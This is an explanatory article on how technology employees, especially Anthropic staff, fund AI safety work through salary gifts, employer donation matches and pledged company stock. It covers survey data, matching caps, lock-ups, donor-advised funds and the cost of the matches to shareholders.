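# Technology-industry employees as donors to AI safety

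## Who the donors are and what they have to give

Some software engineers, researchers and other staff at technology companies donate salary or company stock to AI safety causes, meaning nonprofit research, policy and field-building work (recruiting and training people for the field) that aims to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Some of these donors write ordinary software. Others work at the companies that build the most capable AI models, so they earn their money from the industry that worries them and can give more as it becomes more valuable.

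For years, most AI safety funding came from sources other than technology employees. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been a major funder of the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and it draws mainly on the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Employees now matter more as donors because of their stock. Many of the 5,300 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

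### What each group owns

An engineer at a large publicly traded company such as Google receives cash and shares. The shares are easy to sell soon after they arrive, so donating them takes little more planning than donating cash, and the size of the gift depends on yearly pay.

Start-up staff also take part of their pay in shares, but these are shares in a private company, so there is no open market for them. The company usually restricts who may buy them, and many start-ups fail before anyone can sell. An engineer whose shares are worth a lot on paper can therefore have only a salary to give from.

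AI company employees (the staff of firms that build leading AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) mostly started out in the same position as other start-up staff. DeepMind is the exception, since shares in its parent company, Alphabet, trade publicly. Anthropic staff stand out because their stock rose so fast. The company was valued at $380 billion in mid-February 2026, according to the AI news site Transformer in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* A funding round in May raised the valuation to close to one trillion dollars, according to Fortune (2026), and by the November stock market listing it was $1.5 trillion. The share price rose somewhat less than fourfold because the company issued new shares along the way, but employees who simply stayed in the job still saw the value of their existing stock multiply within a year.

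### How stock turns into a gift

Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares, that an employee receives as part of pay. An engineer might join a private AI company with a grant of 4,000 shares, worth $10 each at the time. The shares vest, meaning the engineer comes to own them on a schedule, here 1,000 a year for four years. An engineer who quits after two years keeps 2,000 shares and loses the rest.

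After two years, the share price is $50 and the company holds a tender offer, an organised sale in which shareholders in a private company can sell shares to investors or to the company. The engineer sells 400 shares for $20,000 before tax. For most staff of a private company, a tender offer is the only realistic way to turn their equity into cash. Anthropic opened one in February 2026 that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares.

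A year later, the company holds its IPO (initial public offering), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. Another 1,000 of the engineer's shares have vested, and at the new price of $100 each, the engineer's 2,600 shares are worth $260,000. But a lock-up, often about six months long, bars insiders from selling or transferring most of their shares after an IPO, including by donation. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees are in this position in December 2026 and cannot sell or gift most of their shares until the spring. If our engineer plans to donate 500 shares, the gift is worth $50,000 on the day of the IPO, but it could be worth $75,000 or $30,000 by the time the lock-up ends.

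In the United States, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), the legal class of charity that includes most research and education nonprofits. Most employer matches, in which a company adds its own money or stock to an employee's gift at a set ratio, also require the recipient to be a 501(c)(3). Political campaigns are not in this class, and donors cannot deduct gifts to them.

An engineer who wants the tax deduction now but has not chosen a charity can give to a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account from which the donor later recommends grants. The gift is irrevocable and deductible immediately. The 500 shares may therefore count as given, both for tax purposes and in any tally of donations, well before a research group receives any money from them.

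### Engineers who earned to give

Software engineers were giving away large parts of their income long before this stock existed. In the early 2010s the idea spread through effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money and time where they do the most good. Some members took well-paid jobs in order to donate a large part of their income, a practice called earning to give. In an early survey of the movement, about a third of respondents who named a career said they were aiming to do this.

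The same survey shows an early sign of the link to AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit already studying the risks of advanced AI, ranked fourth among the recipients of the respondents' 2013 gifts, behind three charities working on poverty and disease.

Few donors from that period have been as open about their money as Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who worked at Google for much of it, and his wife, Julia Wise. When CBS News featured them in *Family Gives Away Half Their Income To Help Others*, Kaufman was 29, Wise had two part-time jobs, and they had given away more than $128,000 of the roughly $250,000 they earned the year before. *Donations*, which Kaufman keeps up to date, lists their gifts since 2003. From 2017 to 2021, while Kaufman was at Google, they earned about $2.5 million and gave away about $1.25 million. They gave the most in 2021, when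 they donated $400,000 of the $782,000 they earned.

Hardly any of that money went to AI safety by name. The large recipients in the Google years were the Against Malaria Foundation, the Malaria Consortium, the charity evaluator GiveWell, and a series of effective altruism funds, which may have passed some of it on to AI work. The couple's giving changed after Kaufman left Google in 2022 for a nonprofit project that looks for new pandemics in wastewater. Income fell to $153,800 in 2023. That December the couple gave $37,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in US government jobs, and a year later it received most of an $80,000 donation from them.

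By 2025 AI dominated the list. The couple gave $142,484 that year, 81% of their income. Only about $10,500 went to GiveWell, and the rest went to five other organisations, including the Secure AI Project, the Civic AI Security Program and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The total excludes $28,000 for the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two state legislators who support AI safety regulation.

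Kaufman gives two reasons for drawing on savings to donate so much at once: the opportunities seemed more urgent, and other people's donations would probably increase over the next few years. The second reason is largely about Anthropic. In December 2025 Kaufman argued publicly that many of its employees shared an effective altruist outlook and might soon be rich. If they were about to give to the same charities, donations made before their money arrived would do more than later ones. One couple's accounts are weak evidence about engineers in general, but they show a donor of the older kind already changing a household budget because of the giving expected from the newer kind.

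It is harder to say how many donors of the newer kind there are. Several well-known people at Anthropic, including the researcher Amanda Askell and the co-founder Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public and legally non-binding promise to donate at least 10% of income. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, guessed that dozens or even hundreds of their colleagues had also signed. It also counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. They were still a small share of Anthropic's staff, which numbers in the thousands.

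Outsiders can trace employees' political gifts because US campaigns must disclose their donors. By Transformer's count, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates. Charities have no comparable duty, so the size of employees' charitable giving up to early 2026 must mostly be inferred.

### What surveys show, and whom they miss

The closest thing to a survey of these donors is the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. The 2020 wave is the most recent to include questions about donations, and it covered gifts made in 2019. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1,423 people answered the donation question and reported giving $10.7 million in total. The median gift was $528. People earning to give in for-profit jobs made up about 15% of the sample and gave nearly half the money.

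In the 2019 wave, 42% of those planning to earn to give had a background in software engineering, compared with 27% of all respondents. People already earning to give had lower incomes than the stereotype suggests. In the 2018 wave, the median non-student who was earning to give made $70,000 and donated $3,000, and fewer than 40% made more than $100,000.

Many people counted as earning to give had barely begun to donate. In the 2020 data, the median person earning to give donated 4.6% of income, less than half the 10% set by the Giving What We Can Pledge. Those who had joined the movement by 2014 gave around 20%. Some of that gap is surely due to age and seniority, and some to less committed early members having stopped answering surveys.

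Only a minority of these donors' money went to AI safety in 2019. Only about a fifth of respondents named any recipient. Those who did reported giving $418,403 to charities working on AI and the long-term future, roughly a quarter of the $1.7 million they gave to global poverty.

The newest wave of the survey, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. The share who called earning to give their main career strategy rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15%, and AI risk moved up in respondents' priorities. Both changes suggest more money for AI safety from salaried donors, but without donation figures we can't tell from the survey how much more.

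These samples are missing the people who matter most for the totals. Rethink Priorities cites estimates that about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists complete the survey, but only about 20% of Giving What We Can members do. Busy people with high incomes are probably less likely to complete a long questionnaire, although large donors may be keener than most to report their giving.

The survey's total depends heavily on whether a few large donors respond. In the 2020 wave, six respondents with incomes of at least $1 million gave 35% of the total. The organisation's rough guess was that effective altruists below the billionaire level gave $43.6 million a year, about four times what the survey recorded.

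The survey has two other gaps that matter more for AI safety. Engineers who worry about AI but don't identify with effective altruism have no reason to take it, and there may be many of them by now. The donation figures are for 2019, before Anthropic existed. They are a fair guide to what engineers give from salary, but are almost no help in estimating what AI company employees with several million dollars in stock might give.

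### Founders, companies and investors

Three other kinds of donor often hold the same stock as these employees, and their sums are easily confused with the employees' own. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, distinguishes that pledge from the company's charitable fund and its match of employees' gifts. Transformer's article on what Anthropic employees will give away calculates only one large sum, $37.8 billion at the February valuation, and that sum belongs to the co-founders alone.

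Anthropic itself is also a donor. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund at the expense of all shareholders, whereas an employee who donates vested stock gives up personal wealth. Matching shares also come from the company, but only after an employee gives, so it makes sense to track them together with the employee's gift. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed investors before the IPO gave them a glimpse of what its charitable giving would cost them.

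Early investors are the last group. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna had moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. The stake's value depends on the same share price as an engineer's 2,600 shares. But Moskovitz and Tuna have a professional grantmaker to spend the proceeds, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. The engineer has to decide where to give while working full-time, perhaps using an account at a donor-advised fund.

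## Giving from salary and the employer match at large technology companies

Engineers who give from salary can often get their employer to match the donation. Several of the largest technology companies match donations dollar for dollar in cash, usually up to $10,000 or $15,000 a year. Anthropic's match of donated stock is newer and has its own terms.

### From the pay packet to the charity

An engineer at one of these companies who wants to give to a nonprofit that studies AI risk can log in to the company's giving portal, find the nonprofit and enter an amount. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia have all used Benevity, a firm that runs such portals for employers. Employees can pay by payroll deduction, credit card, PayPal or Apple Pay, according to Benevity's *Employee Giving Program*, and the portal can add the employer's match automatically.

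Some employees give to the charity directly, for instance by cheque, then upload the receipt to the portal and request the match. Benevity sells employers a tool that uses AI to scan these receipts and confirm the donation, so nobody has to review them by hand.

The charity must also be eligible for the match. Microsoft's *CY25 Max the Match* requires a nonprofit to register with Benevity and be a 501(c)(3) or the foreign equivalent. According to a 2014 staff guide, Apple employees could choose from charities the company had already approved or nominate others. A nominated charity had to go through vetting and accept Apple's terms before it could receive a match.

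The company pays its match after the employee gives. Under Apple's guide, the match was due within 60 days of a gift made through the portal. For a direct gift, the 60 days began when the employee requested the match, which could be up to a year after the gift. A charity could therefore wait up to 14 months for the company's half of a donation.

### What six companies offer

Microsoft has the highest cap in the table below, at $15,000 per employee per calendar year. Apple and Nvidia match up to $10,000, according to Apple's *We count on you. And you can count on us* and NVIDIA's *About Our Foundation*. Google raised its cap from $7,500 to $10,000 in March 2020, according to its pandemic-response post *COVID-19*. Double the Donation's *Google’s In-Kind Donation Program Guidelines*, part of a commercial database of employer matches, also lists $10,000, plus a separate $10,000 for disaster and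 international relief that is unlikely to help an AI safety group.

Meta's figure is the least certain. It comes from a list kept by Wounded Warriors, a veterans' charity that advises donors to confirm the terms with their employer.

Amazon has no standing match, according to the same list, but has run short campaigns. In 2019 it matched employees' gifts to 20 nonprofits in the Seattle and Arlington areas that provided housing, shelter or other essential services (Amazon, *Every dollar helps*). In 2020 it matched up to $10,000 per employee, but only for 12 organisations working on racial justice (Amazon 2020). Neither campaign matched gifts to AI safety organisations.

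| Company | Match and yearly cap | Per volunteer hour | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1:1 up to $15,000 | $25 | Microsoft, terms for 2025 |
| Apple | 1:1 up to $10,000 | $25 | Apple, undated |
| Google | 1:1 up to $10,000 | $10 | Cap from Google, 2020; the rest from Double the Donation, undated |
| Nvidia | Up to $10,000, apparently 1:1 | $30 | Cap from NVIDIA, 2026; hourly rate from Double the Donation, undated |
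| Meta | 1:1 up to $10,000, unconfirmed | Not listed | Wounded Warriors, undated |
| Amazon | No standing match | Not listed | Wounded Warriors, undated |

The payments for volunteer hours go to the charity. At Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia they count towards the same cap as matched money, so an Apple engineer who volunteers for 40 hours uses up $1,000 of the $10,000 annual cap.

Some of these caps have hardly moved in years. Apple set its cap at $10,000 when it launched its scheme (MacRumors, *Apple Institutes New Charitable Matching Program for Employees*, 2011), and inflation has since cut the cap's value by roughly 30%. Microsoft raised its cap from $12,000 to $15,000 in the early 2010s (Meisner, *Microsoft Employee Giving Campaign enhanced to raise next billion for nonprofits*). Nvidia's cap has risen more, from only $2,500 with a one-to-one match in an older set of guidelines (NVIDIA,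 *Matching Gifts Program*).

Most salaried donors probably never reach the cap. Any of the standing matches in the table would double the $3,000 median gift of people earning to give in the 2018 EA Survey. The match adds relatively little to the largest donors' gifts. Google's general match, for example, could have added at most 2.5% to the $400,000 that Kaufman and Wise gave in 2021.

### A $15,000 gift under a $10,000 cap

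Suppose an engineer has $15,000 to give and an employer that matches donations one-to-one up to $10,000 per calendar year. If the engineer gives it all in December, the company adds $10,000 and the charity gets $25,000. The company doesn't match the last $5,000.

Now suppose the engineer gives $10,000 in December and $5,000 in January. The company matches both payments in full, and the charity gets $30,000. The engineer spends the same amount, and the charity waits a few weeks for part of the money.

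Giving the extra $5,000 in January uses half of the new year's matching allowance, so the charity gains only if the engineer would otherwise have left that half unused. That is likely for someone making a one-off gift, perhaps out of a bonus. An engineer who gives $15,000 every year gets $10,000 matched every year, and moving some of the money from December to January makes no lasting difference.

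Splitting a donation to use two years' matching allowances also depends on each company's calendar. At the network equipment maker Cisco, gifts through the portal counted towards the 2025 allowance if employees made them by December 30. For gifts made directly to a charity, Cisco went by the date of the match request, so an employee could presumably give in December, claim in January and use the new year's allowance. Nvidia's older guidelines set the allowance by fiscal year, which ends in late January. If that rule still holds, gifts on December 30 and January 2 count towards the same allowance, and an Nvidia engineer who wants to split a donation has to wait until February to make the second gift.

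### Which AI safety groups qualify

An AI safety nonprofit with its own 501(c)(3) status, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), can normally receive matched gifts once it is on the employer's portal. MIRI's donation page has a Double the Donation search tool where donors can look up their employer, and MIRI asks those who expect a match to send an email.

Many AI safety projects are too new or too small to have their own charity status. They can receive matched money through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts donations for a project and passes them on. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, has sponsored several young projects, according to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. The employee looks up the sponsor on the portal and names the project. Under Apple's 2014 terms, the charity had to spend matching money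 on the purpose the employee had chosen.

Other groups take donations through a larger charity. Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the transition to advanced AI, takes them through Giving What We Can, the organisation behind the 10% pledge. Donors in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands can deduct these gifts, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*. A donor who wants a match would probably have to look for Giving What We Can, rather than Forethought, in their employer's donation portal, and should check that the employer's contribution will also reach Forethought.

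Political giving does not qualify for a match. Apple refused to match gifts for primarily political purposes, and employers that match only gifts to 501(c)(3) organizations would not have matched Kaufman and Wise's 2025 campaign donations. These employers also would not match an engineer's direct payment to an independent researcher, though they may match a gift to a charity that makes grants to researchers.

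Gifts to foreign charities are harder to match. Microsoft accepts the international equivalent of a 501(c)(3), and Apple also had an option for giving abroad. But Apple warned staff that vetting a charity outside the United States could take several months, and it held back the money until gifts to that charity had reached $250. A small British or German research group with one supporter at the company might decide the paperwork isn't worth it.

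Under its guide, Apple accepted donations from "a charitable gift fund in your name", which seems to mean a donor-advised fund, so an engineer could claim the match on a grant from the fund to an AI safety charity. Payments into the fund were probably not eligible, because Apple excluded gifts to "community trusts or similar organizations", which often run donor-advised funds. Other employers may have different rules, which are worth checking before putting money into a fund.

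### Whether donors give more because of a match

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List tested how matching offers affect donations. They sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal American nonprofit. A third of the letters were ordinary appeals. The rest said that another supporter would add one, two or three dollars for every dollar given, and the researchers assigned the ratio at random.

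Karlan and List found that offering a match raised the share of people who gave by 22%, from about 1.8% to 2.2%, and raised donations per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. Matches of two or three dollars per dollar donated brought in no more from donors than a one-to-one match. The effect appeared mainly in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, with little sign of it elsewhere.

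One difficulty with this experiment is that the matching letters told readers both that their gift would go further and that somebody with money thought the charity deserved it. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul separated the two in *Matched Fundraising* (2011), an experiment with about 14,000 regular attendees of the Bavarian State Opera. All the letters asked for money for a charitable project. Some readers also learned that a donor had already given €60,000 outright, and others that the donor would use that sum to match their gifts.

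People who heard only about a large donor's €60,000 gift gave about €132 on average. Those offered a one-to-one match gave about €92, and those who heard of no large donor gave €74. The match therefore brought the project more money in total once the large donor's share was included, but people gave less of their own money than when they only heard about the large gift.

An employer match may lead an engineer to give less instead of increasing what the charity receives. If the company matches gifts dollar for dollar, an engineer who wants an AI safety charity to have $10,000 can give $5,000 and let the company pay the rest. The match then saves the engineer $5,000 and adds nothing to the charity's income. If the engineer would give $10,000 with or without the match, the charity receives an extra $10,000 from the company.

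Neither experiment shows which type is more common among technology employees. The letters offered a match once, when asking for a donation, whereas an employer's match is available all year and some staff don't know about it. The experiments do suggest that raising a company's match above one-to-one would do little to make employees give more, and that the company would mostly be giving more of its own money.

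### Where the company's money would have gone

Even if the engineer's own gift stays the same, the company's half may not be new money for charity, depending on how the company budgets for it.

In 2022 Meta offered Facebook users a donation match, separate from its staff scheme. It promised to match donations from people who signed up to give monthly, once they had made a second payment (Dalton Smith 2022, *New Way to Support Nonprofits This Giving Season*). Meta had set aside $7 million, to be given out first come, first served, according to The NonProfit Times' *Meta Spending $7 Million To Stoke Recurring Donations*. If enough people signed up to exhaust the fund, the $7 million would have gone to charity anyway, and one more donor could only have changed which charities got some of it.

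Standing employer matches are usually capped per employee, which suggests that the company pays more when its staff give more. Nvidia's figures fit this. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, staff gave more than $34 million and directed nearly $30 million in matching funds, according to NVIDIA's *FY26 Foundation Annual Report*. Staff gifts grew by nearly 28% from the previous year, and matching funds grew by 34%. If Nvidia had a fixed budget for matches, its contribution would have stayed level.

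Nvidia could still have paid for the extra matches by cutting its other donations, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Staff and company contributions totaled $61 million in fiscal 2025, according to NVIDIA's *FY25 Foundation Annual Report*, and $83 million in fiscal 2026. Excluding staff gifts and matches, the totals were about $12 million and $19 million, though some of that may be the value Nvidia puts on volunteer hours. Its profits were also growing very fast, so these figures don't show what a company would cut in a bad year.

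For a donor who cares mainly about AI safety, whether the match adds to total charitable giving matters less than whether it adds to funding for AI safety. If a Microsoft engineer's claim displaces a company grant to a food bank, the AI safety group still gains at the food bank's expense. The match is new money for the field unless the company would have given it to AI safety anyway, which seems unlikely because ordinary matching budgets are spread across many causes. Donations from Microsoft's staff and the company's matches went to 36,500 nonprofits and schools in 2025.

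MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser drew $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on risks to humanity's survival. If MIRI's donors had given less, much of that money would probably have gone to a similar group. A $10,000 match from Google is smaller, but more likely to be money that AI safety groups would not otherwise have received.

### Matched income at AI safety organisations

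MIRI also gives a rare hint of how much employer matching brings in. It received about $1.8 million from around 350 donors in that fundraiser, before the Survival and Flourishing Fund's match, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Its first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million. The later additions, up to $200,000, included employer matches, cheques sent before year-end and grants from donor-advised funds. MIRI published no separate figure for the matches, but unless many were already in the January count, they made up well under 11% of what its donors gave.

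Charities may also have agreed not to publicise income from employer matches. Apple's 2014 terms barred charities that accepted a match from identifying Apple as a contributor, and barred employees from publicising their requests.

The caps limit how much matching can raise for the field. At companies with a $10,000 cap, a thousand engineers would each have to give $10,000 to AI safety and claim the full match to bring in $10 million a year from their employers. Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI that amount in a single donation in early 2026.

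## Anthropic's matching of donated stock

Anthropic gives three shares to charity for every share an early employee donates, up to half of the employee's equity. An employee who donates about $3.3 million in stock can therefore bring in $10 million from the company. The limit rises with the value of the employee's stock, while Google's general match is capped at $10,000 a year.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the donation-matching contract among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 with its S-1, the registration document for its IPO. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from older job listings, comments by staff and reports on those documents.

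### Terms for early and later staff

In 2022, Anthropic's job listings advertised a three-to-one match on donations of up to half of an employee's equity grant. By early 2025, Anthropic offered new recruits a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of the grant, according to its careers page. Staff who joined in 2024 or earlier kept the older terms.

The table shows what happens when an employee under each set of terms pledges as much as the company will match.

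| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined in 2025 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares per donated share | 3 | 1 |
| Most the company will match | Half of equity | A quarter of equity |
| Employee's stock in this example | $10 million | $4 million |
| Employee pledges | $5 million | $1 million |
| Company adds | $15 million | $1 million |
| Total for charity | $20 million | $2 million |
| Employee keeps | $5 million | $3 million |

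An early employee can direct to charity up to twice the value of the stock they received as pay, compared with half for a newer employee. For someone with $10 million in stock, the maximum is $20 million on the early terms and $5 million on the newer ones.

The seven co-founders do not get the match. The value of their pledge implies that their combined stake was worth about $140 billion at the IPO price. A three-to-one match on half of that would have cost $210 billion in new stock, or about 14% of the company.

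About half of Anthropic's staff take part, according to Canelakes, or roughly 2,600 people if that refers to the current workforce. The figure doesn't reflect how much each person pledged, so someone who pledged 2% of their equity presumably counts the same as someone who pledged 50%.

Much of the pledged stock seems to belong to early staff. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. An average that high requires about 65% of the pledged stock, by value, to qualify for the three-to-one match.

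### When a pledge becomes binding

Employees' pledges appear to be firmer than the founders'. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's S-1 describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. By contrast, one employee wrote publicly that they had made a "legally binding pledge" of half their equity to charity. The employee now thinks the decision may have been a mistake but writes about it as settled, which suggests that withdrawing isn't simple.

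Another explanation is that the pledge is binding because the employee has already transferred the shares to a donor-advised fund (DAF). Whether a contract or a transfer makes the pledge binding matters to employees with unvested shares, since only a contract can cover shares they will receive later. Once shares are in a DAF, the gift is irrevocable regardless of what the employee signed beforehand.

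When employees leave, anything they have put in a DAF stays there. Charity loses any pledged shares that have not vested, along with the match on them. It is less clear what happens to the match on pledged shares that have vested but not yet been transferred. For someone on the three-to-one terms, that match could be worth millions of dollars to charity.

An employee who leaves can also lose some votes. Anthropic's S-1 provides for Class E shares, a special class for staff, and according to Rijo these disappear if the holder goes to work for a rival. They carry votes on a few matters but have no economic rights, so they have no value as a donation.

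### From the pledge to a grant

Suppose the early employee in the table donates vested shares worth $5 million to a DAF. The company adds $15 million in new Class N shares, which have no vote but carry the same economic rights as the publicly traded Class A shares. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A charity should therefore get the same price for its matching shares as any other seller.

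Anthropic matches donations with non-voting stock, so a large match does not give charities a say in how the company is run. Some charities hold shares that do carry votes, but Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares of two of them.

The employee can recommend grants from the DAF once it has sold shares for cash. Most employees' stock is under lock-up until spring 2027. Even after that, the employee has no deadline for recommending grants, because DAFs have no annual payout requirement.

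Anthropic matches donations only to 501(c)(3) recipients. The organisations that run donor-advised funds (DAFs) usually have that status, so Anthropic's matching shares can arrive before the employee has chosen a charity. The charity need not work on AI, and an employee could send the whole $20 million to malaria prevention or a university.

The wait for cash is a problem for small AI safety groups that need to pay salaries now. Manifund, a platform that raises money for charitable projects, suggested a solution when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Its *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* gives the example of an early employee who wants to give $100,000 to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The employee contributes $25,000 in stock, and the three-to-one match brings the total to $100,000. An outside donor then pays MATS in cash and takes over the financial interest in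 the shares, which stay in a charitable account until someone can sell them.

Under such a swap, MATS would have received its $100,000 about two years before most employees could freely sell or donate their stock, but the outside donor's charitable account would have received all the later growth. Anthropic's valuation has risen 25-fold since then, although the share price has risen by less. A charity able to wait would have done much better by holding the stock, though nobody could have known this when Manifund made the proposal.

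### What the match costs shareholders

Anthropic funds the match by issuing new shares, so it records an expense but spends no cash. The expense exceeded $660 million between October 2025 and March 2026, according to figures for prospective investors that Weinberg reported. Anthropic excludes it from adjusted operating profit, a measure that leaves out certain costs.

A match expense averaging $330 million a quarter is large enough to change how profitable Anthropic looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.85 billion. An expense of $330 million would have cut that profit by 18% and lowered the margin to about 9%. The actual third-quarter expense may have been quite different, since it depends on how many shares employees donated and their value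 at the time.

The lasting effect on shareholders is dilution, meaning each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. TechCrunch's estimate of $53 billion in matching stock assumed a share price of $95, which implies about 560 million shares. Anthropic had about 18 billion shares at the IPO, including those it expected to issue under existing commitments, so the match comes to roughly 3% of the company. If the 18 billion already includes the matching shares, the price investors paid at the IPO took the dilution into account.

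The $660 million expense for those six months covers only a small part of this, equal to about 0.2% of the company at the February valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic must therefore have recorded most of the matching stock in other periods, or has yet to record it.

The match is only part of the stock that Anthropic and its people have promised to give away. The company's new fund and the founders' and employees' commitments would together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Only the shares the company adds come at other shareholders' expense.

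### The case for the match and the investors' objection

An investor might object that shareholders are paying for donations they did not choose. If Anthropic kept the 3%, each shareholder could decide whether and where to donate their part of it. Leaving the expense out of adjusted profit strengthens the objection, because the match was part of what Anthropic offered recruits, and offering them higher pay instead would also have been a cost.

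Recruitment is also the best commercial argument for the match. Under the older terms, a recruit who plans to donate half their stock anyway can direct four times as much to charity as they could without a match. A rival would have to offer that person far more stock to make up the difference. A recruit who doesn't donate costs the company nothing extra. The match therefore appeals most to people who want to do good with their money, and Anthropic probably wants to hire many of them.

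The match also gives those people a reason to stay. Suppose the early employee's $10 million in stock vests evenly over four years, the share price doesn't change, and the employee quits after three. They lose $2.5 million in stock, half of which they had pledged. Charities lose that $1.25 million and $3.75 million in matching shares. Someone who doesn't mind losing personal wealth might still stay for another year to direct $5 million to AI safety research.

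Anthropic can also defend the match as part of its purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets them spend on goals other than profit. The argument is weaker for this programme, however, because employees can send the matching shares to charities unrelated to AI.

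Shareholders who dislike the match have little power to end it, because the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Investors could have chosen not to buy, since Anthropic filed the matching contract more than three weeks before the IPO, but the match seems to have deterred few of them. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed.

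The match's effect on how much employees give is harder to judge. Karlan and List found that raising the ratio above one-to-one did not increase small gifts by mail, but people may respond differently when deciding whether to donate half of their stock. The employee who described the pledge as legally binding gave exactly the maximum that Anthropic would match, which suggests that the cap influenced the amount. However, the same employee expected to donate most of the remaining stock without a match. For donors like this, the match mainly adds the company's money to gifts they would have made anyway.

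The timing of the pledge may matter as much as the matching ratio. For most of Anthropic's existence, employees could pledge a share of their equity when they joined, before anyone knew what it would be worth. Promising half of a stock grant that might end up worthless is easier than giving away $5 million. The same employee remembered the pledge as a fairly easy decision.

### Why newer staff get less

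Anthropic does not seem to have explained publicly why it cut the match for new hires, but cost is a likely reason. Under the older terms, the company could owe up to $1.50 in matching stock for every dollar of an employee's equity. Under the newer terms, the maximum is 25 cents, five-sixths less.

Anthropic may also have had less need for the match by 2025. When it was small, it had to offer something unusual to recruit people who could earn a salary at Google. Once investors valued it at tens of billions of dollars, its ordinary stock grants were attractive enough to many recruits. It was also hiring more people, including many with no connection to effective altruism, so a generous match would have applied to a growing amount of stock. All of this is inferred from the timing, and a tax or accounting problem could also explain the change.

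Anthropic kept the old matching terms for existing staff, who may have joined partly because of them. Cutting their match would have broken a promise and made them doubt the rest of their pay package.

### What other AI companies offer

OpenAI employees had to wait for permission to donate their stock. The company eventually told current and former staff with eligible shares that they could join a donation round, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. A source told the outlet that OpenAI had used the prospect of donating equity to attract recruits and was about 18 months late in keeping its promise. Once the company announced the round, staff had only a short time to sign up.

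The delay could have cost charities a lot of money, because some employees who received six-figure stock packages in 2019 could donate millions of dollars. The Verge contrasted OpenAI's offer with the one-to-one match on Anthropic's careers page, which was by then the less generous of Anthropic's two sets of terms.

Google DeepMind's staff can donate vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a round, because Alphabet's stock trades publicly. But if they get the same terms as other Google staff, the general match adds at most $10,000 a year. If a DeepMind researcher donated $5 million in Alphabet shares, charity would receive $5.01 million in total, compared with $20 million if an early Anthropic employee donated the same amount.

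### How the match steers money away from politics

The match favours charities over political work, including advocacy for AI regulation. A 501(c)(3) may publish research on AI policy and do limited lobbying, but it cannot support candidates. Advocacy groups that want to lobby heavily often register as 501(c)(4)s, a different class of nonprofit that the match does not cover.

An early employee with $1 million in stock to donate can give $1 million to a 501(c)(4) or, with Anthropic's match, $4 million to a charity. The political group would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. For a newer employee, it would have to do more than twice as much. Taxes widen the gap because donors can't deduct gifts to political 501(c)(4)s, as a reader pointed out in a correction to Transformer.

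This is why the employee with the binding pledge had second thoughts. They wrote that the value of political giving might outweigh both the tax advantages and the match, which is striking because they could direct four dollars to charity for each dollar of their own. This is only one person's view, and the employee says they may be wrong.

The match gives employees a reason to favor charities only up to the cap. After pledging half their stock, the early employee in the table still has $5 million, none of which can be matched. Tax is then the only financial reason to prefer a charity. An employee who wants to support both research and advocacy can give the matched half to research groups and the other half to advocacy groups. The match probably has little effect on ordinary campaign contributions, because US law limits how much each person can give to a candidate. It matters more for large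 gifts to advocacy groups, which have no such limit.

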